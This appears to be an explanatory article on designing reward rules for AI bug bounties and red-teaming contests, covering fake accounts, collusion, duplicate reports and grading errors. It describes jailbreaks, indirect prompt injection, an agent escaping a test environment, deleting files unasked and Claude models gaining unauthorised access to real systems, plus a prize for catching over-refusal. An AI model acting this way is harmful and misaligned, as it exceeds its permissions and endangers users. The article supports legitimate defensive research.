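# Rewarding outsiders for finding AI failures: payment rules that resist fake identities, collusion and hoarding

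## What these schemes buy and the three ways they are abused

A bug bounty is a company's offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws in its software and report them privately. Technology firms have made such offers for years. AI companies, government institutes and contest platforms now make similar ones for failures of AI systems, such as a chatbot that explains something it should refuse to explain or an AI assistant that leaks its user's mail. The organiser (whoever runs the scheme, sets its rules and pays the rewards) is paying to learn of a failure before someone with worse intentions finds it.

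The organiser doesn't know most of the people who claim these rewards, and they can study the rules as closely as the organiser can. One person can pose as several finders, a group can coordinate its reports, and a finder can delay reporting a failure until it is worth more. How often this happens depends a good deal on the payment rules.

### Standing bounties and timed contests

Google runs one of the world's largest bounty programmes. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how it handles reports. In a step called triage, Google's own security engineers check each report, judge how serious the problem is, and pass anything real to the team responsible for the product. Most reports lead to nothing. If several reports concern the same underlying problem, the engineers mark them as duplicates. For the rest, reviewers set a payment up to the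 maximum in a public price table, with bonuses for a good report and deductions for reasons such as the flaw being hard to exploit. In 2023 Google paid 632 people from 68 countries across all its programmes.

This kind of bounty is open all year, and its cost depends on what people find. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has run one for security flaws since April 2023 and had rewarded 409 of them by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

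In a timed contest, by contrast, the organiser fixes the prize pool beforehand, accepts attempts for a few weeks and divides the money by rank, speed or number of successes. AI contests of this type are usually called "red teaming", which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. One of the biggest so far ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform belonging to Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh. Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming* reports that nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,000, making 1.8 million attempts on 22 AI agents and succeeding about 62,000 times. That is less than $3 per success. In the Google programme that Wang and colleagues studied most closely, 487 researchers found 957 distinct bugs in two years, or about two each. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the contest counted successful attempts and Google counted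 separate flaws, but an organiser who expects tens of thousands of successes can hardly offer a bounty-sized sum for each.

Contest organisers split the prize pool into many small awards. The prizes in Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* included $300 for the first person to achieve every target in a round against a given model, $100 for each of the first 50 newcomers to succeed at least once, and $500 for each of the 20 people who found the most cases of a model refusing a harmless request.

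If someone tricks the organiser of a standing bounty into paying twice, the organiser loses the money. A contest pays from a fixed pool, so the same trick takes money from the other contestants instead.

Some schemes mix the two forms. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a program that offered up to $25,000 per finding, as a bounty would, but was open only to invited researchers and ended on 18 May of that year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the program with HackerOne, a bug bounty platform.

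Besides the organiser, these schemes can involve a platform and judges, and the judges need not work for either. Gray Swan (2025) announced that the US government's AI Safety Institute would join its British counterpart in evaluating submissions to the 2025 contest, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the supporters. The organiser's job can also be split between those who fund the prizes and those who run the contest. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that four AI companies put up the $300,000 in prizes for a contest that Gray Swan ran in the autumn of 2026. Participants come from varied backgrounds. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

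Attackers who never take part also matter, even though no contest rule applies to them. They largely determine what a finding is worth, because there is little point in paying for a failure that nobody would exploit.

### AI failures and software bugs

A *jailbreak* gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. For example, a user might find a way to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, which it normally declines to do.

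A *universal jailbreak* is a single method that gets a model past its safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a programme in which 183 active participants worked from a list of ten such questions. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail.

A *dangerous capability* is something harmful that a model can do, regardless of its safeguards. For example, an agent might search the software around it, find an unknown security flaw and exploit it to escape a test environment. Fredrikson told Kahn that Gray Swan monitors its contests for signs of this.

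*Misbehaviour by an agent* concerns models that can take actions, such as browsing the web, sending mail and running programs. For example, an agent asked to book a flight might send the user's passport number to a stranger because a web page it visited contained hidden instructions to do so. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. An agent can also misbehave without an attacker's involvement.

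*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, calls all such problems "flaws". It defines flaws as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Because the policy can be implicit, a finder and an organiser can easily disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

Disagreements can arise over software bugs too, but AI failures have some awkward properties of their own. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an input that produces a failure on one run may not do so on the next. The safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026, alongside its older security bounty, requires that a hijacking of one of its agents be reproducible at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026), so checking such a report takes repeated trials.

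A finder can also easily reword or translate a successful attack and submit it as new, so an organiser who pays per report may pay many times for one weakness. Longpre and colleagues point out that some flaws affect many developers' models at once, and that whoever finds one must report it to each developer separately.

A programmer can often close a software hole for good, but a developer who retrains a model or adds a filter may stop the reported attack and leave similar ones working. OpenAI gave this as a reason for excluding model safety issues from its original bounty. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's statement that such issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI's newer safety bounty still excludes jailbreaks, which it leaves to occasional private campaigns. Partial fixes still add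 up. In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-guarded models within about a day, but Fredrikson told Kahn that the labs have made their models substantially more robust since.

### One finder and two friends

Suppose a company offers $10,000 for finding an AI failure and splits the money equally among all the accounts that report it. Dana and a stranger each find the failure, but Dana's friends Ivo and Ruth find nothing.

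If Dana reports once, she and the stranger get $5,000 each. If she opens a second account and reports again, she holds two of three shares, or about $6,667. A third account brings her to $7,500. These extra accounts are *sybil identities*, accounts run by someone who already takes part under another. Whether they are worth opening depends on the *identity cost*, which is the money, time or risk each additional accepted account requires. The second account earns Dana about $1,667 and the third only about $833 more, so she would open one extra account if the identity cost were $1,000 and none if it were $2,000.

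Dana could also abuse the scheme without fake accounts. She tells Ivo and Ruth what she found, each of them reports it, and the three collect the same $7,500 between them. This is *collusion*. Checking passports would have stopped the sybil identities, but it doesn't stop collusion, because Ivo and Ruth are real people.

Groups sometimes gain by looking smaller than they are. Suppose the company also pays recruiters, and Ruth recruited Ivo, who recruited Dana, who found the failure. The three form a *referral chain*, a line of people ending at the finder in which each person recruited the next. To discourage finders from inventing recruiters, the company pays $10,000 to a finder who came alone and only $9,000 in total to a chain of three. The rule achieves this, but it also gives Ruth and Ivo a reason to hide their part. If Dana reports as though nobody had recruited her, the three can privately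 divide $10,000 instead of $9,000.

*Hoarding* can be done alone. Dana keeps the failure to herself because she expects to earn more from it later or elsewhere, perhaps in next month's contest. She risks someone else reporting it first, and the company cannot fix the failure while it is unaware of it. Bounty increases give finders a reason to wait. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when OpenAI raised its security bounties in November 2026, the midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, with a top payout of $172,000 including bonuses. OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports still waiting for a decision and promised to make up the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days, so people who had reported shortly before the increase lost nothing by it.

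### Rules that make cheating pointless

Organisers mostly forbid these abuses. Gray Swan's *Machine in the Middle* contest, for example, limits each person to one account, with disqualification as the penalty, and requires participants to keep their solutions private until 30 days after it ends. Such rules help only to the extent that organisers can catch offenders, and they will struggle to prove that two friends have talked.

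Another approach comes from mechanism design, a branch of game theory. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes it as the study of rules that lead to good outcomes even when participants act strategically. Applied to false identities, it means accepting that one person can take part several times and writing the rules so that they gain nothing by it.

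A *payment rule* sets how much each participant gets for every possible set of reports. A *dominant strategy* serves a participant at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the others do. If Dana can never do better than to report at once under her own name, whatever Ivo, Ruth and the stranger do, then honest reporting is her dominant strategy. A payment rule is *incentive-compatible* if telling the truth is in each participant's best interest; the strong version requires truth-telling to be a dominant strategy.

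*Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks* (Tang and Zhang, 2023) studies rewards for people who answer a question or pass it on to someone who can. It adds a *budget limit*, a fixed maximum for total payments. A contest has this limit built in, while a standing bounty has one only if the organiser sets it. A payment rule is *sybil-proof* if nobody earns more by using extra identities, and *collusion-proof* if no group earns more by coordinating, for example by posing as one person.

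A useless scheme can easily satisfy these conditions. For example, a company that pays nobody has a sybil-proof scheme. Conitzer and Yokoo make the same point about elections: if a coin toss decides the winner regardless of the votes, nobody has a reason to vote at all, so nobody has a reason to vote twice. It is harder to satisfy the conditions while offering rewards that people will work for. For referral chains, Tang and Zhang prove that no rule can be sybil-proof and collusion-proof and still pay everyone on the chain.

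The word "sybil" in this sense dates from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which is about peer-to-peer networks, where many people's computers share storage or work. Such a network may keep copies of a file on several machines in case one of them is hostile, but this gives no protection if one machine is posing as all of them. Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, this attack is always possible except under assumptions too strict for any large network. For instance, the network can require every newcomer to do a hard computation, but a participant with ten times the computing power of the weakest machine can still pass for ten participants.

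Auction theorists found the same trick independently. In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, which extends their conference papers of 1999 and 2000, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) studied a well-known auction for several goods in which each winner pays the loss that her presence causes the other bidders. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy as long as everyone uses one name. Suppose one bidder values each of two goods at 7, and her only rival offers 12 for the pair and nothing for either good alone. Under one name, she wins both goods and pays 12, which is the rival's loss. If she uses two names, each bidding 7 for one good, she still wins both but pays only 10 in total. Each name pays 5 because its presence reduces the value of what the other bidders get from 12 to 7, and that 7 goes to her other name. Yokoo and colleagues regard false names as a very restricted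 kind of collusion that is easier to carry out online, since another e-mail address costs so little.

*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) connects the two lines of work by comparing their assumptions about the identity cost. This cost is in effect infinite in ordinary mechanism design and zero in most work on false names. Sybil research typically considers one attacker who can create identities cheaply among honest people who never create any. The paper lets the cost vary, and Dana's shares of the $10,000 follow its simplest example. The cost also varies widely among AI schemes. It is close to zero where entrants need only an e-mail address, and much higher where researchers must apply for an invitation and the organiser looks for experienced people, as in Anthropic's 2025 programme.

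## Deciding what counts as one valid finding

The example of Dana and her friends assumed that Dana had found exactly one failure. With real reports, the organiser first has to establish how many valid failures there are. A loose definition allows one weakness to earn several rewards, but a strict one excludes real problems, and the people who found them may not bother to report again.

### From submission to payment

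A report goes through up to six steps. The finder submits it, the organiser tries to reproduce the failure, a grader decides whether it meets the rules and how serious it is, someone compares it with earlier reports, the finder may appeal, and the organiser pays.

When an outsider submits a report, the vendor has to decide whether that type of problem is in scope. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. Of these vendors, 36% had no public reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies. Those that did mention them disagreed about what to accept. Ten of 14 accepted prompt injection, three of 11 accepted jailbreaks, and one of seven accepted hallucinations, in which a model presents something invented as fact. The most common reasons for refusing a type of problem were that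 it had no demonstrable impact (eight vendors), that the model was behaving as expected (seven) and that nobody could reproduce it consistently (five).

Finders have a reason to describe a failure as whichever kind pays. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may pay, case by case, for an unlisted flaw that gives a direct path to user harm and has a discrete fix, so someone with a jailbreak will try to describe it as a path to harm. Harmful actions by an agent that fit no listed category qualify if the harm is "plausible and material", which two reasonable graders could interpret differently. OpenAI's safety and security teams can move reports between their two bounties, which helps honest finders who picked the wrong form and makes it harder to collect both bounties for one failure.

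The grader then tries to reproduce the failure. OpenAI requires an agent hijacking to work at least half the time, but a grader can only estimate that rate from a limited number of runs, and OpenAI did not specify how many in its announcement. Suppose the grader makes ten runs and accepts the report if at least five succeed. A hijacking whose true success rate is 30% has about a 15% chance of passing, and a finder who submits it from three accounts has a 39% chance of getting it accepted at least once. With 40 runs and the same 50% threshold, each submission would pass less than 1% of the time.

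When reports overlap, Anthropic's public security bounty, in rules dated 7 May 2026, pays only for the first report received, and only if Anthropic can fully reproduce the problem from it. The second condition stops finders from claiming priority with a vague early report and filling in the details later.

### Splitting one failure into variants

Suppose Dana finds a jailbreak and rewords it four times. If the company pays $10,000 for every accepted report, she can earn $50,000 from one discovery by submitting all five versions. If she sends each version from a different account, the company cannot easily tell that one person wrote them all.

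Anthropic's security bounty programme pays only once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually trace the cause to specific code. Language model failures can seldom be traced so precisely, so the organiser needs another way to judge whether two reports describe the same failure. Comparing their wording doesn't help much, because a translated report shares no words with the original.

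A better test is to count two reports as one finding if the same fix stops both. The count then depends on how the organiser repairs the system. A narrow filter might stop only Dana's first version and leave the other four to count as new findings. Broad retraining might stop her jailbreak along with several unrelated ones by strangers, who would then lose their rewards. Anthropic, for example, is working on a general repair of the step at which Claude Code, its programming tool, asks the user's permission to run a command. It warns in its rules that it will probably close new reports of ways around that step as duplicates if the repair will cover them. Anthropic avoids paying repeatedly for a problem it already knows about, but someone who finds a new way around the step may get nothing, and can't check what the unfinished repair will cover.

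An organiser can also remove the temptation through the price. Write P(k) for the payment for one method that works on k of the organiser's targets, such as k forbidden questions. Splitting a report into two, covering a and b targets, gains nothing if

P(a + b) ≥ P(a) + P(b).

For example, if a method that works on one target earns $1,000, a method that works on five must earn at least $5,000. If it earns more, five people with unrelated narrow methods can profit from the opposite trick, combining their methods in one report and sharing the larger reward. Only a flat rate per target makes both tricks pointless. If the organiser also pays just once for each target, Dana earns nothing by rewording. But a stranger who reaches the same target through a different weakness also earns nothing, even though the organiser would have wanted to know about that weakness.

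### Fixed questions and the word "universal"

OpenAI's bounties for biological risks use a fixed list of questions and reward whoever first gets the model to answer all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to do this with a single prompt, using ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. The single prompt had to work from a clean chat and avoid setting off OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept these conditions but cut the list to five questions and dropped the prize for using several prompts.

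Rewording a winning prompt earns nothing here, because only the first success gets the main prize. But a contestant with a separate narrow method for each question could exploit the vagueness of "one prompt" by joining the methods into a single long text and claiming the larger prize.

The length of the list also affects what "universal" means in practice. If a method has a 70% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it has a 17% chance of working on all five questions in a list of five, but only a 3% chance of working on all ten in a list of ten. A contestant who knows the questions can also tune a prompt until it works on those and little else. The organiser could test for this by trying the winning prompt on questions that no participant has seen.

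In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned this bounty into an ongoing private programme with rolling applications and doubled the reward to $50,000. From 28 July the programme covered only GPT-5.6. OpenAI promised to tell participating researchers about later changes in scope, so the public may not hear about them.

Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. OpenAI can give smaller awards for partial successes at its discretion. Because participants can't publicly compare decisions, they will have trouble telling whether OpenAI treats similar partial successes alike. The agreement may also keep them from warning other companies whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic's security bounty, by contrast, explicitly leaves researchers free to report similar vulnerabilities elsewhere.

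Anthropic's own contests for universal jailbreaks are mostly over, but it published more about their results. In the first, announced in 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "novel, universal" jailbreak. The 183 active participants together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none of them got all ten answers with a single method. The prototype they attacked refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so their failure is only weak evidence that a system customers would accept could resist the same attacks.

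The second contest was a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The contest drew 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic ruled that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, because the participant had supplied parts of the last answer and substantially changed the method for some other questions. The other two had used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

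Anthropic paid $55,000, although the two advertised prizes came to $30,000. The other $25,000 went to the two entrants who had passed every level without qualifying for either prize. This generosity probably spared Anthropic an argument over the borderline case, but an organiser who does it regularly teaches contestants that near misses are worth submitting.

Anthropic followed this with the invitation-only programme of spring 2025. That May, it moved the participants to a new programme built around Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that later tests of an improved defence found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours.

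Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic has used HackerOne to collect jailbreaks that unlock the hacking abilities of its Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which announced the programme, distinguishes three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets past the filter only for requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic still excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty, whose rules give an e-mail address for reporting them.

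### What a 2% error rate is worth

A grader will sometimes make mistakes even under a clear definition. Suppose, for illustration, that a company pays $10,000 for the first accepted report of a certain failure, and that its grader wrongly accepts 2% of bad submissions, with each mistake independent of the others. Dana has found nothing, but each worthless submission gives her a 2% chance of $10,000, or $200 on average, which is excellent pay if writing one takes her ten minutes.

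With n submissions, her chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes one half at the 35th submission. The company might limit each account to five submissions, which holds her chance to 9.6% and her expected earnings to about $960. But with 20 accounts, she gets 100 submissions and an 87% chance of collecting. As long as the reward remains unclaimed, another account is worth about $960 to her, so the limit works only if the identity cost exceeds that.

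Now suppose a second grader with the same error rate independently checks everything the first accepts. A bad submission gets through only if both graders wrongly accept it, which happens 0.04% of the time.

| Dana's bad submissions | Chance of payment, one check | Chance of payment, two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.04% |
| 5 (one account) | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| 100 (20 accounts) | 87% | 3.9% |

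An extra account is now worth about $20 instead of $960. The second check also adds little work, since only about two of every 100 bad submissions reach it. Its value depends largely on whether the two graders make different mistakes. If the second is the same AI model with the same instructions, it may accept many of the bad submissions that the first accepted. If it accepted half of them, Dana would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one bad submission through in 100 tries.

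More checking also means that more good submissions are wrongly rejected. If each grader wrongly rejects 5% of them, requiring approval from two graders in a row rejects nearly 10%. Anthropic mainly described wrongful rejections when it reported errors from its 2025 demonstration. Its automated grader was a Claude model that compared the contestant's result with an answer from a model without safeguards and judged whether enough details matched. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a rerun. Most of the people affected ran the grader again. Honest contestants need that option, but Dana needs free reruns too.

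The same is true of appeals. If a fresh grader hears every appeal, a bad submission gets a second 2% chance, and its overall chance of acceptance rises to almost 4%. The organiser can reduce this to about 0.08% by sending successful appeals through the second check as well.

Finders also need a way to challenge the organiser's claim to have fixed something. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), relaying an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that a security researcher sent Anthropic two jailbreaks, which the company marked "resolved". The researcher later retried one, found that the same prompts still worked, and says the company did not answer. The account is one-sided and second-hand, but the problem could also affect payment. If a jailbreak still works after the organiser has closed the case, a second finder may report it in good faith, and the organiser must decide whether the report is a duplicate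 or a new finding about a failed repair.

### Dangerous capabilities and rare misbehaviour

Graders can assess a jailbreak by comparing the answer with one from an unguarded model. They have no such reference when a finder reports that a model can do something dangerous that no model could do before. Someone with the right expertise has to judge whether the result would work, and trying it out may be dangerous or illegal. The grader must also separate the model's contribution from the finder's, because an expert who picks the one useful suggestion out of 50 has done much of the work.

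The danger also depends on what else is available. The draft scale that Anthropic published for its hacking programme grades jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by adding up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

If the first score is zero, the whole grade is zero. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw then would have earned a high grade, but one that does so today earns zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

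A dispute in June 2026 shows how much can depend on this comparison. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government responded with export controls on the model. Anthropic then found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models it tested could produce the same code. It classed the jailbreak as minor, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The comparison is persuasive, but Anthropic was grading a failure of its own product. Outside judges should be considered for reward programs because a company that owes a reward has a similar interest in a low grade.

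Anthropic offers its scale as a common language for companies and governments, but it would need changes before anyone used it to set payments. A jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score for availability, while one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets zero. If payment followed the total score, a finder could earn more by leaking the method before reporting it.

People can disagree even about what type of damage some harms cause. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes a contest Twitter held in 2021 to find unfair behaviour in its software for cropping pictures. Entrants proposed scores for their own submissions under a published rubric, and four judges graded them. The rubric gave a basic score for the type of harm and multiplied it by factors such as severity and the number of people affected. The Algorithmic Justice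 League, a campaign group, objected that giving higher scores to harms affecting more people discouraged the search for harm to small minorities. The group also regretted that Twitter had not published the winners' scores, which would have shown how the judges applied the rubric.

Rare misbehaviour is hard to reproduce. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files without permission once in every 1,000 tasks. A company with millions of users would want to know, but the failure falls far short of a 50% reproduction rule. The organiser would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A single transcript is also weak evidence, because the finder may have provoked the behaviour in a part of the conversation that the transcript leaves out. A workable rule would have to specify the task, the number of runs and the failure rate that qualifies, and require a complete log of all runs, including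 those without a failure.

Outside finders have no access to some of the evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the company's July 2026 search of records from its own security tests, which found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic began the search after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. A bounty could not have led outsiders to search those records, because they did not have them.

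### What a common report format adds

Many disputes start with a report that lacks the details needed to check it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations before designing FLARE-AI, their common reporting form. One of OpenAI's forms had four required fields, while the form used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had 18 to 20. Developers said they need to know the model, its exact version, how the finder reached it (through a website or another company's product, for example) and where the finder was. Of these details, most forms asked only for the model's name.

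FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. If the third answer is yes, FLARE-AI stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing such evidence can be a crime.

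The form would mainly help a reward scheme reproduce failures and group reports. An organiser can quickly find reports of the same type of flaw, reached in the same way in the same version, and then check whether they are variants of one failure. The form alone can't settle that, and a finder can disguise a duplicate by filling in the fields differently.

FLARE-AI can also send one report to many developers, flaw databases and security agencies at once. One flaw may then earn a bounty from each affected developer, which is reasonable, since each has its own product to fix. Participants in a scheme like OpenAI's bio bounty could not share reports this way unless the non-disclosure agreement allowed it. FLARE-AI stores nothing centrally by default, so it does not provide an independent record of who reported first. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, and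 the designers fixed the problems that came up, but they have not yet measured whether the form speeds up triage.

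## How large the reward should be

The reward has to be large enough to make people search for failures and report them instead of selling or exploiting them. But a larger reward makes every abuse more profitable. If the company in Dana's example raised its reward from $10,000 to $30,000, her second account would earn her $5,000 instead of $1,667, so an identity cost of $2,000 would no longer deter her. A worthless submission with a 2% chance of acceptance would earn $600 on average instead of $200. Whether the increase is worthwhile depends on how many more real failures it brings in.

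### What Google got for higher rewards

The best evidence comes from ordinary software. In July 2024 Google raised rewards in its main bounty programme by as much as 200%, after barely changing them since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in the most sensitive group of products (Tier 0) went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive group stayed the same. Wang and colleagues studied the 957 bugs reported between January 2023 and December 2024. They stopped there because AI tools for bug hunting spread in 2025 and other companies raised their rewards.

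The average number of bugs per month rose about 37%, from 35.4 before the reward increase to 48.3 after it. The higher rewards may not be the reason. Wang and colleagues estimated a sudden jump of ten bugs a month in July 2024, on top of any existing trend, but the 95% confidence interval ran from eight fewer to 28 more. When they left out bugs in Google's cloud products, the overall rise disappeared. Google had opened a separate cloud programme that October, and the publicity alone may have attracted reports. But a large grant in December drew some of the best researchers away from the main programme, which could have hidden a rise there.

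The results look different for the most valuable bugs. Economists measure how strongly the number of reported bugs responds to the reward by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in bugs reported divided by the percentage change in the reward. With an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the reward brings in 20% more bugs.

| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
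|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptionally good report | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The increases in Tier 0 bugs and exceptional reports remain when cloud bugs are excluded, and the Tier 0 figure is the only one of the four with a statistically significant jump in July 2024. The elasticity for Tier 0 bugs is very uncertain, though, because the baseline was about one bug every three months. Severe bugs in general responded no more strongly than ordinary ones. Google had tied its largest reward increases to the product affected, and researchers seem to have shifted their effort to the products where rewards rose most.

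These elasticities are also based on what Google actually paid, which depends on the mix of bugs as well as the listed rates. In two other Google programmes, the average payment per bug rose by 76% even though the rates had not changed.

The number of people reporting for the first time stayed roughly constant from month to month, but the newcomers now included a small, unusually productive group. None of this group had come from Google's other programmes, so some may have switched from other companies' bounties. People who had reported before the increase also found more Tier 0 bugs and wrote more exceptional reports. The share of bugs in Tier 2, which covers normal Google applications, fell by half. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across bugs incidentally and need only enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, while a few professionals choose their targets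 by the size of the reward.

If that is right, an organiser who raises rewards should do so mainly for the rare findings that matter most. Tripling every reward would triple Dana's gain from a second account but might bring in only a third more findings.

### Why HackerOne's figures look lower

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) estimated the elasticity of valid reports with respect to bounty size across many companies' programmes on HackerOne, using more than 3,800 monthly observations from August 2014 to January 2020. The estimate was between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme, which received four valid reports a month. At 0.2, doubling the bounty is associated with roughly half an extra report a month.

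That is close to Google's 0.21 for all bugs. It differs greatly from Google's figures for Tier 0 bugs and exceptional reports, which Sridhar and Ng could not examine separately because they had no data on severity. If a company doubles its bounty and gets four serious bugs instead of four trivial ones, their measure shows no response. They say their estimate is probably too low for this reason.

The bounties in Sridhar and Ng's data were also much smaller, with a median of $367, whereas Google paid an average of about $1,500 per bug even before the increase. An extra $367 is unlikely to change a professional's plans. HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners, who want exposure, care little about how much a bounty pays, and that the best hackers care more.

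Google was also the only large programme to raise its rewards in the period studied. It may have drawn some of its gain from other companies, so a company that raises rewards at the same time as its rivals should expect a smaller gain. This could apply to OpenAI's 2026 increases if other AI companies match them.

### The race against attackers

*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a bounty as a way for a software vendor to help researchers find flaws before attackers do. The vendor first chooses when to release its software and how much to pay for severe and minor flaws. Researchers and attackers see these choices, then simultaneously decide how hard to search. Only the first to find a severe flaw gains from it, because the vendor pays only the first reporter and an attack alerts the vendor to the flaw.

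Write K for the chance that the released software contains a severe flaw, P for a person's chance of finding it first, and e for her effort. An honest researcher who would receive a bounty b and a gain in reputation r maximises

K × P × (b + r) − c × e² / 2,

where c sets how costly effort is. An attacker maximises the same expression with the illicit gain W in place of b + r, and possibly a different c. The vendor wants the highest value from its release after subtracting the expected damage from attacks, the bounties, and the cost of minor flaws that users run into. A later release contains fewer flaws but earns less.

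In equilibrium, a researcher's effort is K(b + r)/(Nc), where N is the number of people searching for severe flaws. A larger bounty therefore makes researchers search harder. In the main version of the model, attackers' effort doesn't change, but they win less often because researchers are searching harder. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) uses a version in which attackers do adjust their effort, and a larger bounty still makes them less successful.

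For example, suppose two researchers and two attackers search for a flaw that has a 50% chance of existing. A breach would cost the vendor $40,000 and earn the attacker $10,000. A researcher values the reputation from finding the flaw at $2,000, and full effort costs each searcher $1,000. Without a bounty, if the flaw exists, an attacker finds it first two thirds of the time, and the vendor's expected loss is $13,333. A $12,000 bounty reduces the attackers' share to 42% and the vendor's expected loss to $11,833, including the bounty. This is the best bounty for the vendor, because a larger one would add more to expected payouts than it would save in damage.

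The best bounty rises by 50 cents for each additional dollar of breach damage and falls by 50 cents for each dollar's worth of reputation the finder gains. Public credit can therefore replace some of the cash, although an organiser that requires secrecy can offer less of it.

The model assumes that honest researchers stay honest, whereas *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* lets each hacker choose between reporting a flaw and misusing it. In this second model, a bounty leads some would-be attackers to report flaws instead. This improves security overall, but the bounty may make the remaining attackers search harder. In some cases, the company should lower the reward as more cooperative hackers join.

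It is unclear how much a company must pay to compete with illegal buyers. Wang and colleagues note that exploit brokers, who buy flaws to resell them, tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounties, but only for a narrow selection of flaws. Sridhar and Ng found that finance companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies outside the sectors they singled out. Hackers may prefer to exploit flaws that lead to bank accounts rather than report them, but banks may also have better defences.

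Finding a flaw before attackers do is worth little if they would never have found it. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) points out that fixing such a flaw may do harm, because the fix can reveal it. HackerOne worked with researchers from MIT and Harvard to model the market for unknown flaws. *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes the model, concludes that rewarding better discovery tools depletes attackers' stock of flaws more efficiently than paying more for each flaw.

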